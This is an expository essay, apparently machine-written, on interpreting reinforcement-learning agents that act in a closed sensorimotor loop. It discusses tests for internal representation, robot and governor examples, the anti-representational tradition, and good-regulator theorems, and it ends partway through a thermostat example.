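# Interpreting reinforcement-learning agents that act in a closed loop of sensing and movement

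## Agents, loops and internal representations

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a score. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total score over time. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent senses and remembers into an action. In a walking robot or a simulated animal, the policy is usually a neural network, whose many numerical weights are learned rather than written by hand. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what such a network does from what goes on inside it.

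Most of the field's explanations concern networks that take an input, produce an output and stop. But when a moving agent turns, its camera view changes, so some of its skill may lie outside the network, in how its movements shape what it senses next. It is an open question how much of such an agent's behavior can be explained by internal representations (roughly, states inside the network that stand for things in the world) without also considering its surroundings.

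### The loop in two equations

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give a compact description of the arrangement, known as the sensorimotor loop. Time runs in steps. The agent has an internal state x. The environment has a state y, which includes the position of the agent's own body. At each step the agent's state fixes an action, r(x). The environment then changes and the sensors deliver an observation s, after which the agent's state changes as well:

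(yₜ₊₁, sₜ) = e(yₜ, r(xₜ))

xₜ₊₁ = u(xₜ, sₜ)

The function e stands for the physics of the body and the room, and r and u stand for the network. Substituting the first line into the second eliminates the observation, so the pair (x, y) at one step determines the pair at the next, with no other input. Virgo and colleagues keep this pair, the coupled system, deterministic for simplicity, whereas real robots also have noise.

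The reward does not appear in either line. It shaped r and u during training, and the trained agent can run without it.

### Policies with and without memory

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes the standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees the whole state of its environment and the policy maps that state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Agents with bodies usually observe only part of the state, a condition called partial observability.

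A feedforward policy computes its action from the current observation alone, so in the equations above, u does not depend on its first argument. A recurrent policy carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from one step to the next, and computes the new hidden state from the old one and the new observation. Ideally, the hidden state predicts future reward as well as the full history would.

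In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) use T-shaped mazes that require memory. A signal at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, and the agent must remember it because nothing along the way repeats it. In a harder version, the agent also has a heading and sees the signal only when it faces the wall on the goal's side. The signal's meaning for the later turn then depends on how the agent has been turning. Recurrent networks that did not receive their own last action as an input failed to learn this maze at all.

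In other cases, no single observation contains the missing information. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained a recurrent network to push a mass along a line until it rests at a target. The network receives the mass's position but not its velocity. Early in training, it pushes the mass back in proportion to its distance from the target, and the mass swings wider and wider. Progress then stalls until the network learns to infer the velocity and the motion becomes stable.

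Feedforward controllers can overcome some of these limits with outside help. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, describe two common methods: the computer gives the network several past observations along with the current one, or it supplies a clock signal to pace a rhythmic gait. In both cases the surrounding software holds the memory, so a search of the network's activations for a state carried over from the last step would find nothing.

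### Three tests for a representation

Machine-learning papers often call any pattern of activations a representation. Every network has many representations in this sense, so asking whether it has any is trivial. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three stricter criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science: information, use and misrepresentation. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient.

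Carrying information is the easiest standard for a representation to meet. A state carries information about something if knowing the state helps a person guess that thing more accurately. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. The paper adds that the format of the information matters. The signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder can extract it.

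The second criterion is that the agent uses the information. A state can hold exactly what the task requires, in an easily readable form, even if nothing downstream depends on it. So the test has to be causal, which means changing the state and checking whether behaviour changes as one would expect from its supposed content.

The third and most demanding requirement is that the state must be able to be wrong, or to stand in for something the agent is not currently sensing. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) states that information is always true, whereas a representation may not be. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person in prism glasses who reaches left for an object that is on the right. The state of that person's visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's does, so measuring the amount of information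 cannot reveal the mistake.

Whether the target is present matters for a related reason. While the lamp, the cup or the predator is in view, an account of how the agent and its surroundings affect each other may be enough to explain what the agent does. Once the target is gone, the agent's behaviour can no longer be coupled to it. Philosophers call abilities that deal with absent or highly abstract things "representation-hungry", but they disagree about whether even these require stored content. *Structural representations* gives the example of a person who plans a future trip by moving around a digital map, which is useful even though nothing it depicts is happening at the time.

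An internal representation in the strict sense is a state that passes all three tests.

### Two robots and a lamp

Two wheeled robots are in a room with a single lamp. One has a light sensor on each side and drives forward, turning towards the brighter side. It is one of the simple vehicles familiar from Valentino Braitenberg's work in the 1980s, which Virgo and colleagues count among the agents that manage their tasks with apparently no model. The other robot has the same sensors and a recurrent network. It works out where the lamp is, stores that position relative to its own body, corrects the stored position as it moves, and steers towards it.

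Both robots reach the lamp when it is on, and both carry information about where it is. In the robot that compares two sensor readings, the difference between the readings varies with the lamp's direction. In the robot that remembers the lamp's position, the hidden state contains that position directly. Both robots also use this information to steer, since adding a constant to the comparing robot's left reading makes it veer left, and overwriting the other robot's stored position makes it drive to the wrong part of the room.

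If someone switches off the lamp while the robots are still turning, the comparing robot's two readings become equal, so it stops turning and drives straight ahead. The remembering robot continues to where the lamp was. It does so even if someone moves the unlit lamp to another corner. This can properly be called an error, because the robot's hidden state still represents the lamp as being in its old position.

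If there is a mirror in the room, the comparing robot may drive at the reflection. We could call that a mistake about the lamp, or say that the robot's signal tracks the brighter side and did so correctly. Baker and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity with electric outlets that people see as faces. A brain area that responded alike to faces and outlets would be either misreading the outlets or correctly registering "face or face-like thing", and choosing between these readings requires an assumption about what the area is for. We don't need that assumption in the dark room, because the comparing robot's signal disappears with the light and so cannot stand in for anything absent.

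The timing of the switch matters more than one might think. If the comparing robot already faces the lamp when the light goes out, driving straight ahead takes it there anyway, and an onlooker would credit it with a memory it lacks. A fair trial cuts the light mid-turn, or shoves the robot off course in the dark and watches whether it corrects. (The remembering robot can correct only if it senses the shove, for instance through its wheels.)

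The remembering robot stores one position and keeps it up to date, but it need not have a world model. A world model is an internal structure that predicts what the agent would observe after given actions, including actions it would not take.

### Tools made for fixed inputs

Information and use do not separate these two robots, which is awkward, because those are the properties that the standard tools examine.

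A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as the lamp's direction, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new data, the activations contain information about that quantity. Researchers usually keep probes simple, often linear, because a powerful probe might compute the quantity itself rather than read it from the activations.

Ablation removes or silences part of a network to see what changes, so it gives evidence about what the network uses. It is imprecise because silencing a unit removes all the information that unit carried. Harding's version would remove only the information about one property and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

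Activation patching replaces a network's activations with those from another run. In a common example, a language model answers "Paris" to a question about the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" when the question names the Colosseum instead. Copying activations from one run to the other, one location at a time, shows which activations account for the different answers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations using a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that a person can name each feature. The features reflect its training data. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may reveal little about goal tracking or planning.

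Aghzal and colleagues also observe that most of the successes of these methods come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Robotics has had much less attention than vision and language, according to *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which studies large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Rush and colleagues note that even the recurrent networks that neuroscientists favour have mostly done open-loop tasks such as classifying text. Fixed inputs are attractive because the network's output doesn't change them. A researcher can compare how a network processes "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", and attribute any difference inside it to one letter.

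In a closed loop, the agent's actions change its next observations, so an altered run and the original no longer receive the same inputs after the first altered action. Aghzal and colleagues studied agents that use a language model to click through live websites. They deleted the option an agent had chosen and compared the altered run with the original, but after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. The same problem applies to robots, whose actions also change what they observe next.

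Probing can also mislead because the agent produces the data. Schlegel and colleagues stress that test data for a recurrent agent must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could actually experience. The agent's own behavior creates many coincidental correlations in those trajectories. Suppose a robot always starts from the same spot and drives to the lamp at the same speed. A probe would then accurately read the distance to the lamp from a hidden state that only counts steps.

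The loop can also hide damage. If the comparing robot's turns are reduced to half strength, it will often still arrive, along a wider curve, because the difference in brightness persists until the robot has turned far enough. A researcher who recorded only arrivals in an ablation study would conclude that the damaged part hardly mattered.

Small errors can also grow in a closed loop, so a network whose outputs are nearly right on fixed inputs can perform badly once those outputs affect its later inputs. Ger and Barak trained two identical networks on the moving-mass task. One learned in the closed loop. The other learned in an open loop, where it received random inputs and copied the outputs of a network that had already mastered the task. Partway through training, the copying network became sharply worse at the real task while its copying error kept falling. When its performance recovered,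 its loss on the task fell by about four orders of magnitude, but its copying error fell by only about one.

Researchers can hold the input fixed by open-loop replay, which runs the network on recorded observations so that its actions no longer affect what it senses. This is a valid and often useful way to measure how the network responds to a given stream of observations, but it does not show where the agent would have ended up. If an altered network turns left during a replay, for example, the recorded light does not shift as the real light would.

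### What an explanation should deliver

Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, sorts explanations by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular stretch of behaviour, or a single action. Methods for explaining single actions typically identify the parts of the observation that most influenced the decision. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) notes that these methods struggle to capture patterns over longer periods. For the comparing robot, such a method would correctly highlight the brighter sensor at every step, but it would not show that the robot reaches the lamp because turning shrinks the difference between its sensor readings until it faces the lamp.

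Schlegel and colleagues list questions that performance measures leave unanswered: how the agent behaves to solve its task, when it makes a long-term decision, and in what circumstances its policy might fail. The last is the hardest to answer with a false explanation. An explanation can always be tailored to fit past runs, so it should be tested on whether it predicts behaviour in situations that nobody used to develop it. Suppose a robot moves towards a lamp. "It turns towards the brighter side" and "it goes to where it remembers the lamp" fit every run in a lit room equally well, but they predict different behaviour when the room is dark, when there is a mirror, or when the lamp has been moved. An explanation that did not predict what the robot would do in those cases would not be worth much, even if it decoded the activations well.

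Aghzal and colleagues studied web agents whose model named nonexistent page elements in about a third of its actions. They found a direction in the model's activations that predicted these errors before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along that direction corrected 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of valid actions. The same push lost much of its effect after a minor change to the way the prompt listed the available actions.

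## The argument that skilled behaviour needs no stored content

The robot that compares two light readings reaches the lamp without keeping any record of where the lamp is. Since the 1980s, some roboticists, psychologists and philosophers have argued that much skilled behaviour works this way. They reject the view that an agent builds an internal description of its surroundings and then consults it to decide what to do. If they are right about trained policies, a search for stored descriptions will often find none, however good the tools are.

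### Office robots and a penguin

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) describes robots whose control is divided by activity. Each robot has several layers that run in parallel, each with its own route from sensors to motors. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places. The layers pass very little information to one another, and there is no central map. Conventional robots of the time used one module to turn sensor readings into a description of the room, another to plan from that description, and a third to carry out the plan. Brooks reported that a series of his robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

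Rodney Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model". A robot with a map of the office has to correct the map whenever someone moves a chair, but a robot that looks again can see where the chair is now. This only helps a robot that can look again when it needs to, and much of the later dispute is about agents that can't.

Brooks made a narrower claim in *Intelligence without Representation* than the title suggests. A historical review with the same title quotes his later remark that people often criticised the paper for advocating no representation at all. He objected to the assumption that a machine needs an objective model of the world, in which it identifies individual things, tracks them over time and keeps one internal item for each. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* concludes that his approach looks promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious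 ones.

Agre and Chapman (1987) described Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. They granted that people often make plans, but thought that a person continually decides what to do now, and that this underlies any planning. Pengi's play looks planned, yet the program has no explicit model of the world.

*Situated Activity*, a set of course notes on this style of programming, gives two sample rules: run away when something chases you, and kick through a wall when you run into one. Together, these rules and a maze produce a repeating cycle of fleeing and kicking, although neither rule specifies repetition.

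A conventional program might store a map, including the fact that block 213 is at certain coordinates and next to bee 23. In the notes, a program in Pengi's style instead uses terms such as "the block I'm pushing" and "the bee on the other side of this block". Each term refers to whatever currently plays that role for the agent, so the program never needs to know which particular block or bee it is. These terms are usually called deictic representations, so the word "representation" is still used even for this kind of program.

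The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg criticised "universal plans", which specify in advance a reaction to every possible situation, and extended his criticism to Pengi. An obvious worry is that such a plan would be too large, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each extra bee and block. Deictic terms help, because one rule about "the bee chasing me" covers every bee. Chapman defended Pengi in *Penguins Can Make Cake* and argued that plans are not necessary for activity, or even necessarily useful.

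These programs prove that some complicated behaviour doesn't need a map, but they prove less about policies trained by reinforcement learning. Brooks, Agre and Chapman chose to leave the map out, whereas training produces whatever internal organisation earns reward, which might include a map even if the task doesn't require one. Pengi's task also suits a program without a map, because the whole maze stays on the screen and the program never has to act on a bee it can no longer see.

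### Watt's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder proposed a part of a steam engine as a pattern for models of cognition, to set against the digital computer. The engine has to turn its flywheel at a constant speed, although the steam pressure and the workload vary. Van Gelder first imagined a computational governor that would do this by repeating a list of steps:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
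2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, then calculate the change in pressure required and the valve adjustment that would produce it.
4. Adjust the valve and start again.

Each step hands a number to the next, and the numbers stand for things such as speed and pressure.

James Watt's governor does the same job with no calculation. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle and swing outwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam gets through and the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

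Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine and τ the setting of the valve. Then:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

dω/dt = F(ω, τ, …), where τ depends on θ

The equation for the arms adds up three influences on their acceleration. Spinning pushes them outwards, depending on the engine's speed and the gearing (n). Gravity (g) pulls the arms, which have length l, down. Friction at the hinges (r) slows them, and without it they would never stop swinging. Van Gelder only sketched the equation for the engine, because all that matters here is that the valve affects the speed.

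To find where the arms settle at a fixed speed, we set their velocity and acceleration to zero. The outward push then balances gravity, which gives:

cos θ = g / (l n²ω²)

Suppose the arms are half a metre long. They settle at about 38 degrees if the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 60 degrees if it turns at 6.3. At any steady speed high enough to lift the arms, the angle determines the speed, so a probe that received the angle would recover the speed without error. But just after the speed jumps from 5 to 6.3 radians per second, the arms are still at 38 degrees, and the valve responds to an outdated angle while they rise.

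Van Gelder denied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, but Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that it does. They agree that a representation is, at its core, a state that stands in for something else and thereby lets the system behave appropriately towards it.

Van Gelder pointed out that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations, and concluded that the notion isn't needed to explain how it works. Bechtel answered that the explanations rely on the notion without using the word. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly. The arms are there because they turn the speed into a position, which can move the valve through a linkage, and someone who didn't see that the arms register the speed wouldn't understand why the device works.

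Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation, and that here even the correlation fails, since the angle lags whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel agreed that correlation is not enough, and held that a representation also needs a user, which here is the valve. Once there is a user, the lag does not undermine his case, because a state whose function is to indicate the speed can misrepresent it by indicating it late or badly.

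Van Gelder considered his objection about the loop the deepest. The arm angle and the engine speed determine each other's behaviour at every moment, and he thought "representation" was too simple a notion for that relationship. Bechtel saw no conflict, since a state can stand in for a quantity and also help to change it, and he seems right. The robot that remembers the lamp's position steers by that memory, and steering changes where the lamp is relative to its body, but the stored position still represents the lamp.

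Bechtel establishes only a modest claim about the governor itself, though. If the spindle's drive belt slipped, the arms would sag, the valve would open and the engine would race. Bechtel could fairly call that a misrepresentation. But like the robot that compares two light readings, the arms could not go on indicating something they had lost contact with, in their case the engine's speed. Bechtel calls the governor's representations very low-level.

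Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks the debate has relied too heavily on the governor. He suggests a comparison with the MONIAC instead, a computer that uses flowing water to model a national economy. Its parts influence one another continuously, as the governor's do, but its water levels are designed to stand for amounts of money. Continuous mutual influence is therefore not evidence that a system lacks representations.

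It also does not stop anyone from explaining a system by its parts, which matters for ablation and activation patching. Bechtel separates the governor and its engine into three components that work on different physical principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. This kind of explanation assumes that the overall activity results from simpler tasks and that identifiable components perform them. Bechtel treats both assumptions as rules of thumb that can be false in a given case.

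### Beer's falling objects

The governor only has to hold one quantity steady, but the cognitive scientist Randall Beer studied simulated agents that have to choose between two responses. In his best-known experiment, from 2003, an object falls towards an agent that can move only left and right. The agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has a round body, seven rays that sense distance and a recurrent network of 14 neurons, of which seven receive the sensor readings, five are in the middle and two drive the motors. A genetic algorithm set the strengths of the connections over many generations, by repeatedly copying and varying the networks that performed best. The best agent achieved about 97% of the maximum score on random trials.

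This agent moves until the object is roughly overhead, then sweeps from side to side beneath it before it either stays or moves away. Its own sweeping produces much of the sensory difference between a circle and a diamond. When Beer swapped one shape for the other early in the fall, the agent treated the object as the new shape, but after a late swap it carried on as if nothing had changed. He found no sharp moment of decision. In his analysis, the discrimination happens in the coupled system, as the network's state and the object's position evolve together towards one of two outcomes.

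The original shape still has an effect after a late swap, but the network need not be what preserves it. By the time of the swap, the agent may already have moved well to one side, and its position could preserve the effect instead. One could test this by putting the agent back under the object after the swap while leaving the network unchanged.

Beer and his colleague Paul Williams later evolved agents for a task that rules out this possibility. The agent first stays still and watches one object fall. A second object then falls, and the agent must catch or avoid it depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the first. By then, the agent's sensors carry no information about the first object's size.

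Beer and Williams imagined freezing the sensory input at each instant and worked out where the network's state would eventually settle. A state that draws in nearby states is called an attractor. Early in the second object's fall there is one attractor, and the network moves towards it whatever the two sizes are. Later there are two, and the network moves towards one if the agent will catch the object and the other if it will avoid it. In the actual task the input keeps changing as the object falls and the agent moves, so the attractors shift while the network approaches them.

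Beer and Williams also measured how information about the two sizes was distributed across the neurons over time, and they regarded the two descriptions as complementary. This makes it harder to cite Beer's work against representation in general. The agent succeeds only because its internal state carries information about an object that is no longer present. In principle, an experimenter could easily test whether that state can also be wrong by overwriting it between the two objects and checking whether the agent compares the second object with one it never saw.

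An even smaller network, which Beer studied with Phattanasri and Chiel, has three neurons. It controls an agent that must open its mouth for edible food and keep it shut for inedible food, and a smell indicates which is coming. The meanings of the two smells occasionally switch, and the agent has to relearn them. The researchers recorded the network's state after each smell and each reward. The states fell into a few clusters, and the transitions between clusters formed a finite-state machine, a scheme of distinct states with rules for moving between them. The machine has two cycles, one for each possible meaning of the smells. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a 1998 reply to van Gelder, Mitchell had argued that a full account of cognition needs both dynamical and computational ideas, and that the central question is how information-processing structures arise in dynamical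 systems. The three-neuron network is a simple example of a dynamical system in which such a structure arises.

### Absent and abstract targets

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio set out the best-known limit on the anti-representational argument, which concerns "representation-hungry" problems. In these problems, an agent must respond to something absent or abstract. The absent thing may be merely possible, as when a person weighs up two holidays and takes neither. Things that share an abstract property may be in plain view but have no simple physical property in common. For example, a robot might have to collect everything in a room that belongs to Maria, but no sensor responds to ownership the way the governor's arms respond to speed.

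One of the anti-representationalists' answers is that a task can look representation-hungry without being so. The comparing robot can reach an unlit lamp if it is already facing the lamp, and Beer's first agent may keep its "decision" in its position. Bechtel, who disagrees with them about the governor, concedes that many tasks thought to require higher-level representations may not, and credits the dynamicists with making people ask whether each task does. Van Gelder also thought that people assume representations partly because they can't imagine how a system could work without them, and that working dynamical models show how.

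Van Gelder and his co-author Robert Port conceded that attractors, trajectories and other features of a dynamical system can be representations. They denied that the system's rules operate on representations, as a computer program operates on symbols. On this view, the state that carries the first object's size in Beer and Williams's agent could well be a representation, though not one that resembles a database entry.

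That deals with absent things better than with abstract properties. The examples above involve speed, shape, size and smell, which sensors detect fairly directly, so they offer little evidence about a robot that has to find Maria's things.

### Perception as an activity

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë applied a similar argument to perception in 2001. They held that perception is an activity, and that to see is to have mastered the regular ways in which one's movements change what one senses. They called these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. For instance, when the eyes move left, the objects in view shift to the right. Turning the head changes when and how loudly a sound reaches each ear, which helps in locating its source. An agent that has mastered these regularities can explore the scene whenever it needs a detail, instead of reconstructing the whole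 scene internally.

But this kind of mastery comes close to the world model that the theory was meant to avoid. Knowing how the view would shift if the eyes moved left, even if they never do, amounts to the kind of prediction a world model makes. Enactive theorists reply that the mastery is a skill the agent exercises in moving and looking, not stored information. They may be right, but we would still need to find out whether a particular network has only the skill or can also make the prediction.

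*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) restates the position for AI. It contrasts enactive approaches with the view that perception builds an internal model of the world. On the enactive account, no internal model could capture the world's richness, so an agent must continually interact with the world, and perception is measured by how skilfully the agent engages with its surroundings. In an example the paper borrows, a system that has learned from recordings of traffic lights may predict the sequence of colours perfectly, but has no way to respond when a light breaks or someone needs to stop the traffic.

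They consider reinforcement learning closer to this ideal than other kinds of AI, because the agent gathers its own data by acting and evaluates behaviour by its consequences over time. But they think it still falls short, because the reward comes from a designer rather than from the agent's need to maintain itself, and because most systems treat perception as a stage that comes before action.

The argument about richness works only against complete models. Bechtel had already noted that the representational view requires stand-ins only for the things that guide behaviour, and a partial model of a room can be useful even if it leaves out nearly everything. Rafiee and Sutton list world models among the formal frameworks that capture part of the coupling between action and perception, so their version of the enactive view allows internal prediction. They also acknowledge that they haven't yet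 made their ideas precise enough to test. For example, they leave open which benchmarks would distinguish skilful engagement from the reproduction of patterns.

### Definitions that settle the question in advance

The choice of definition can decide this argument. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that a state designates a thing if a process that takes the state as input behaves in a way that depends on the thing. By that standard, the governor and almost any other working controller have representations. Bechtel's standard is permissive in another way because, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he allows a state to represent something it has never varied with. A radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks, because its function is to signal them.

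Functions can also be hard to identify. Some cells in a frog's retina fire when small blobs move across their field of view. Bechtel calls them bug detectors rather than blob detectors, because the frog responds to their firing in a way suited to catching bugs. An engineer can say what a governor's arms are for, but for a unit in a trained network we have only the reward, the training environment and the unit's effects on behaviour, and these may fit several descriptions of its function equally well.

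At the other extreme, one could define representations as discrete symbols that a program explicitly operates on. Recurrent networks would then have no representations, and the anti-representationalist would be right by definition. Bechtel suspects that much of the dynamicists' hostility to representations is directed at this symbolic format.

Hutto, Myin and colleagues distinguish using computational models to explain cognition from claiming that the system computes, or that it must compute to be cognitive. Similarly, a researcher may find it convenient to describe a hidden state as "lamp on the left" even when nothing in the agent represents the lamp. The three tests of information, use and possible error are a reasonable middle course, because they don't require a representation to have a particular format and a state can fail them.

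### Where the predictions differ

When an agent does its normal task in normal surroundings, both sides expect its internal states to carry information about the target and to affect behaviour. Even intervening directly on those states may not show which side is right. If someone lifts the governor's arms by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows, as would also happen if the angle of the arms meant "too fast".

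Removing the target partway through an action distinguishes the two accounts, as switching off the lamp distinguished the two robots. If the coupling account is right, the behaviour should lose its direction, whereas an agent that has stored the target's location should continue towards it.

The same goes for changing an internal state while the target is out of sight. An agent with a stored location should head for the new location specified by the change. On the coupling account, there is no stored location to change, so the intervention might disturb the agent's movement but shouldn't give it a new destination. We learn much less from the experiment when the target is in view, because new observations soon correct either kind of agent.

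Another test is to feed an agent's network recordings made by a different agent. Beer's first agent gets much of its information by sweeping under the object. If its network instead receives recordings from a sensor that never swept, the coupling account predicts that its states for circles and diamonds will separate poorly, even if the recordings contain enough information to tell the shapes apart. A network that builds up a description of the object from whatever evidence arrives should separate the two shapes better.

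The two sides also disagree about reuse. An agent that stored a lamp's position could use it to approach the lamp, avoid it or choose between two routes to it, whereas a habit of turning towards the brighter side would only help it approach. An agent might store reusable information for some parts of its task but not others. For example, a walking robot could remember which door to go through and still depend on contact with the floor for each step.

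## Theorems on whether a successful agent must have a model

The case against stored content rests mostly on examples, such as a steam governor or an agent that sweeps under falling objects. A theorem could settle more, because it could cover every successful agent. If all such agents must have a model of their surroundings, a researcher who finds none in a working network should conclude that the tools missed it and keep looking. Several theorems appear to establish this, but each has its own definitions of success and of a model, and its relevance to inspecting a network depends on those definitions.

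### Conant and Ashby's regulator

The best-known claim that a successful agent must have a model comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They believed their proof would give brain science a theoretical basis. They argued that if the brain is a regulator that keeps its owner alive, it must learn by forming models of its environment.

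In their set-up, something happens in a system, a regulator responds, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. Take a room with a heater. On a cold day the room is mild if the heater is on and cold if it is off. On a warm day it is hot if the heater is on and mild if it is off. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event. Conant and Ashby call it successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

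H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes turned the heater on and sometimes left it off on cold days, so that the same event led to two different outcomes. We could then shift some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the rest without affecting the outcomes. The regulator then has one response to each event, turning the heater on when it is cold and leaving it off when it is warm. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function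 of the system's events.

This result is much weaker than their title suggests. One reason is that the proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Suppose the room also had a stove that warmed it exactly as much as the heater. A regulator could choose between the two at random on cold days and do equally well, but its response would not be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them unnecessarily complex.

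*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function may also be constant. In a cellar that stays mild unless someone heats it, the best rule is to leave the heater off, and this rule counts as a model of the cellar even though it ignores everything that happens there. Low entropy doesn't require good outcomes either, so a machine that kept the room freezing in all weather would count as a perfect regulator.

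The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives a more charitable reading. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary noise behaves as if it first works out the state of the system and then chooses a response, but it might reach the same responses without working out the state. The post also gives a modified theorem, with a condition under which the regulator must build an internal model.

The original theorem concerns only how a regulator's responses relate to events. Its proof leaves out the regulator's inputs and everything that happens between input and response, so it gives someone inspecting a network almost nothing to look for.

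### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. As Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller that perfectly tracks a signal or cancels a disturbance must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates it. For example, a controller that holds a ship's platform level against a swell with a ten-second period needs an internal part that oscillates with the same period. The classical proof assumes that both the system and the source of the signal are linear, have finitely many variables and follow fixed rules. It also assumes that the error shrinks to zero even if the system differs slightly from its specification. For nonlinear systems, engineers can build controllers with internal models under further conditions on smoothness, stability and what the sensors reveal, but there is no general proof that a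 controller for a nonlinear system must have one. A legged robot is far from linear because its feet repeatedly hit the ground, so the principle can only suggest that if the robot cancels a rhythmic disturbance, its hidden state may contain a matching rhythm. Even if it does, that rhythm would be a copy of the disturbance, and the robot might have no model of the room.

### Reading beliefs from successful regulation

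Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that needs none of those conditions and allows the agent to observe only part of its environment. The theorem still assumes the deterministic sensorimotor loop described earlier, written here as (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)), where y′ is the environment's next state and u(x, s) is the agent's next state.

An observer first chooses a good set G, which contains every pair (x, y) that counts as acceptable. For a heating system, G might contain all the pairs in which the room is comfortable, and for an animal, all the pairs in which its body temperature is survivable.

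The agent and environment may start in an acceptable pair of states and later reach a bad one. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set R, which has at least one member, lies within G, and is forward-closed. Forward-closed means that if the coupled system is in R now, it will be in R at the next step, and so at every later step. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

The model comes from a belief map, ψ, which assigns each agent state a set of environment states. The observer interprets an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). The agent is certain if ψ(x) has only one member, and has ruled nothing out if ψ(x) contains every environment state.

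These beliefs have to change in a reasonable way as observations arrive. Imagine a person who knows that the environment is in some set of states B, takes action a and then observes s. That person can work out which states are still possible:

update(B, a, s) = every y′ for which (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B

In other words, the person works out what a would do in each state in B and discards the results that would have produced a different observation. A belief map is consistent if, for every x and s,

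update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The new belief must include every state that the observation leaves possible. It can include others too, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

To obtain a belief map from a regulating set, let ψ(x) be all the environment states y for which (x, y) is in R. The main step of the proof is that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent:

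1. If R is forward-closed, then for every (x, y) in R, the next pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in R.
2. By the definition of ψ, this means that for every y in ψ(x), the next state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
3. For a given observation s, all the states y′ that can arise in this way make up update(ψ(x), r(x), s). So that whole set lies within ψ(u(x, s)), which is the consistency condition.

Each step also works in reverse. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states that are acceptable under the agent's goal, G, when the agent is in state x. Since R lies within G, ψ(x) always lies within φ(x), so the agent always believes that its goal is met. This proves the theorem that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment, according to which its goal is met and will stay met.

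The proof is short because ψ is just R in a different form. The beliefs add no facts about the agent beyond those that made it a good regulator.

### A thermostat with four temperatures

Suppose a room's temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and that 2 and 3 are acceptable. In each step the temperature rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off. The thermostat's sensor then reads low at 1 or 2 and high at 3 or 4. A low reading switches the heater on for the next step, and a high reading switches it off. The thermostat's only internal state is whether the heater is on.

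Four pairs of heater state and temperature are in the good set:

| Heater now | Temperature now | Temperature next | Reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 2 | 3 | high | off |
| off | 3 | 2 | low | on |
| on | 3 | 4 | high | off |
| off | 2 | 1 | low | on |

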